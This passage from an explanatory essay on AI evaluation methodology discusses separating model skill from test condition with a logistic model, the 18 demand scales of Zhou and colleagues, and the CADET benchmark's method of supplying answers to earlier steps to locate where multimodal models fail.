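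Team B's estimates were more accurate when its layout contained all the features that an agent's rules used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimated object permanence was 0.28 for all the agents and 0.13 for the 13 whose rules used only features in the layout. Estimates of the ability to use ramps remained poor even for those 13, with a typical error of 0.27.

### One score, two explanations

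The layout has no separate place for the agent's condition. Its noise level covers unexplained trouble in the agent and in the environment together. The simplest way to add what is missing is to let c stand for capability, d for the demand of the task, and h for the harm done by a bad condition or situation:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d − h)).

With c = 3, d = 2 and h = 0, the model succeeds 73% of the time. If harm raises h to 1.5, the rate falls to 38%. But a weaker model with c = 1.5 and no harm also succeeds 38% of the time, so we cannot tell from the score whether the skill is weak or the condition is bad.

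Adding more tasks does not help separate skill from condition if the evaluator runs them all in the same condition. On an easier task, with d = 0, the harmed model and the weak one would both succeed 82% of the time. The results depend only on c − h, so any number of tasks can estimate that difference but not c and h separately. The experiments with Team A's agents could separate lava from object permanence because some tasks had one and not the other, and the evaluator likewise has to vary condition to separate it from skill.

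The evaluator therefore needs a crossed design, which tests each model on the same tasks in each condition. The results are easiest to read in log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which equal c − d − h in the formula. Here are two models on tasks with d = 2.

| Model | Usual condition | Bad condition | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (c = 3) | 73% | 38% | 1.5 |
| B (c = 1.5) | 38% | 12% | 1.5 |

The harm is the fall in log-odds, which is the same for both models even though A loses 35 percentage points and B loses only 26. On very easy tasks, with d = −2, the same harm would lower A's score from 99% to 97%, and an evaluator might miss it. Whether skill and condition add therefore depends on the scale, and a difference in percentage points alone does not show that they don't add.

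This design measures only the difference between the two conditions, so a fault present in both stays hidden inside c.

The formula has only three unknown numbers (two capabilities and one harm) to fit the four results in the table, so the evaluator can check how well it fits. Suppose the bad condition harms A by 2 and does not affect B. A then falls from 73% to 27%, while B stays at 38%. An evaluator who assumes the harm is the same for both and fits the log-odds by least squares would estimate the harm at 1 and put A ahead of B by 0.5 in both conditions. In fact, A is ahead by 1.5 in the usual condition and behind by 0.5 in the bad one.

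The evaluator can repair the formula by giving each model its own h. The formula will then fit all four results perfectly, but only because it has as many unknowns as results. The evaluator can no longer use it to predict a third model's score in the bad condition from its score in the usual one, which was the main reason for adding the two parts. The evaluator also can't tell whether A or B has more skill unless somebody decides which condition counts as the standard.

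Test conditions often seem to hurt some models more than others. This happened with Hu and Frank's demanding test methods, the errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment and, less clearly, the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3. The effects of different demands are also not always additive. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* reports that a model did worse on some combinations of mathematical operations than the effects of those operations in pairs would predict.

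### Eighteen scales for any question

Distance and size can describe the demands of a task in an arena, but most tests of language models have no such measurements. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 scales that anyone can apply to a written question. Burden co-wrote the paper, which *Nature* published in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more".

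The length scale separates the amount of work in a question from its difficulty. Putting ten simple sums in one question makes an error more likely without requiring better arithmetic, much as adding disks lengthens the Tower of Hanoi. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, then ran 15 models on them. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If a benchmark repeated the hardest of these questions many times, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability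 would stay at 4.3.

The estimate doesn't fully isolate one skill, because a question can still demand just as much of another. A level-4 science question may also need level-4 reasoning, so a model that fails it could lack either skill. The same problem arises in separating c from h, where the second factor is condition rather than another skill.

Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each model to predict individual results from the 19 numbers. They scored each classifier by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance level. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

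| What the predictor used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The full question, read by a language model trained to predict success | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged numerical codes for the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings predict success no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they do better on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that they capture something general about what makes questions hard for these models. It is weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the classifier doesn't use them. The classifier learns directly how each model's success varies with the ratings, which it could do even if "ability 4.3" were a poor summary of a model's ability.

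Predictions for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks. The figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. All 15 models are now old, and stronger ones would presumably exceed the top of the scales more often. The researchers propose a second set of scales for questions already rated 5 or more.

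### Supplying the earlier steps

Rating a task's demands doesn't show which step in a chain the model got wrong. A model that puts photographs in the wrong order may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged where the camera stood. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, September 2026) tests this by intervening on the earlier steps. Its benchmark, CADET, breaks ten image or video tasks into 46 subtasks and maps how they depend on each other. For each subtask, the researchers give the model correct answers to the subtasks it depends on, wrong answers, or no answers.

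If accuracy is p₀ with nothing supplied and p₁ with correct answers, the share of errors that the correct answers remove is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

The averages below are for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and several versions of Gemini.

| Kind of step | Nothing supplied | Correct answers supplied | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 51% |
| Spatial reasoning | 56% | 67% | 25% |
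| Reasoning about time | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive reasoning | 41% | 72% | 54% |

The models appeared weakest at cognitive reasoning, but when they had correct answers to build on, it was their strongest skill after perception. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' more persistent skill gaps are spatial and temporal.

The step with the lowest accuracy was often not the one where supplying the answer helped most. In one six-step task, accuracy was lowest on the fifth step, but supplying the answer to the second raised accuracy on the last from 27% to 65%, removing 52% of the errors on that step. Across the benchmark, supplying only the most useful answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying them all.

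The wrong answers lowered accuracy on perception and spatial steps for all 12 models, but raised it on cognitive steps for ten of them. In long chains of planned actions, from about the fourteenth step on, a wrong answer to the previous step helped as much as a correct one. This is probably because the model also sees the question that goes with the answer, which indicates what to think about.

Correct answers came with the same earlier questions, which may account for part of their benefit. The 54% for cognitive reasoning therefore probably overstates how many failures resulted from earlier mistakes. Supplying the earlier questions without any answers would be a useful control. Correct answers also sometimes came with boxes or paths drawn on the image, while wrong ones came only as text.

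CADET gives further evidence that the same condition harms some models more than others. When given the correct answers to earlier steps, the four best models reached almost the same accuracy on perception steps, between 88% and 91%. Without those answers, GPT-5.4 lost 28 percentage points on perception steps, while the Gemini models lost 15 to 22. On cognitive steps, GPT-5.4 lost 24 points and the Gemini models lost 35 to 37. No single value of h for "has to do the earlier steps itself" would therefore fit all these models.

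Errors that remain after the researchers supply every listed answer may come from a step that nobody listed, rather than from a lack of the skill named on the listed step.

### What an estimated ability refers to

People choose the features in all three methods, and there is no independent standard for choosing them well. Zhou and colleagues say that their levels have no ground truth. The five people they asked to rate a sample of questions mostly agreed with one another, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings the five settled on. This shows that people and GPT-4o understand the scales in much the same way, but not that questions people find undemanding are undemanding for a model. Zhou and colleagues themselves start from the observation that models can solve college mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. Their test of prediction supports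 the scales better, since badly chosen scales would have predicted little.

*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, builds on the same ratings. It uses 16 scales, again with GPT-4o as the rater, to choose small sets of test questions. If GPT-4o misjudges what some kind of question demands, the mistake will affect which questions later models have to answer.

A list of demands can also omit the one that causes a failure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a model whose score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning questions, fell by nearly 47% during further training. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing, because a training setting had prevented it from learning when to stop. Training on the same data with that setting corrected raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the fall. None of the 18 scales covers knowing when to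 stop, so an ability profile would have shown the failure as weaker reasoning.

A more basic concern is that "navigation ability 2.5" or "logical reasoning 4" may not correspond to anything in the model. Burden and colleagues deliberately make no claim about how an agent works inside, and the agent that went to where it last saw the reward is a reason for their caution. A number can summarise an agent's success on a set of tasks very well even if nothing in the agent corresponds to the number's label. Still, an ability does not need its own part inside the agent. A driver's skill at cornering is surely spread over his eyes, hands and memory. It seems fair to treat an estimate as a measure of skill if it stays about the same when the evaluator changes the tasks and conditions, and as a description of one setup if it doesn't.

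Neither study went far in that direction. Burden and colleagues expect their predictions to hold if easy tasks were removed, but in both experiments they predicted tasks taken at random from the set they had used for estimation. Zhou and colleagues did test new benchmarks, where accuracy declined, but a new benchmark changes the questions rather than h. A new harness or a long, error-filled context would change h. If h stayed constant while the evaluator collected results, those results can't be used to estimate how much a change in h would reduce the model's performance.
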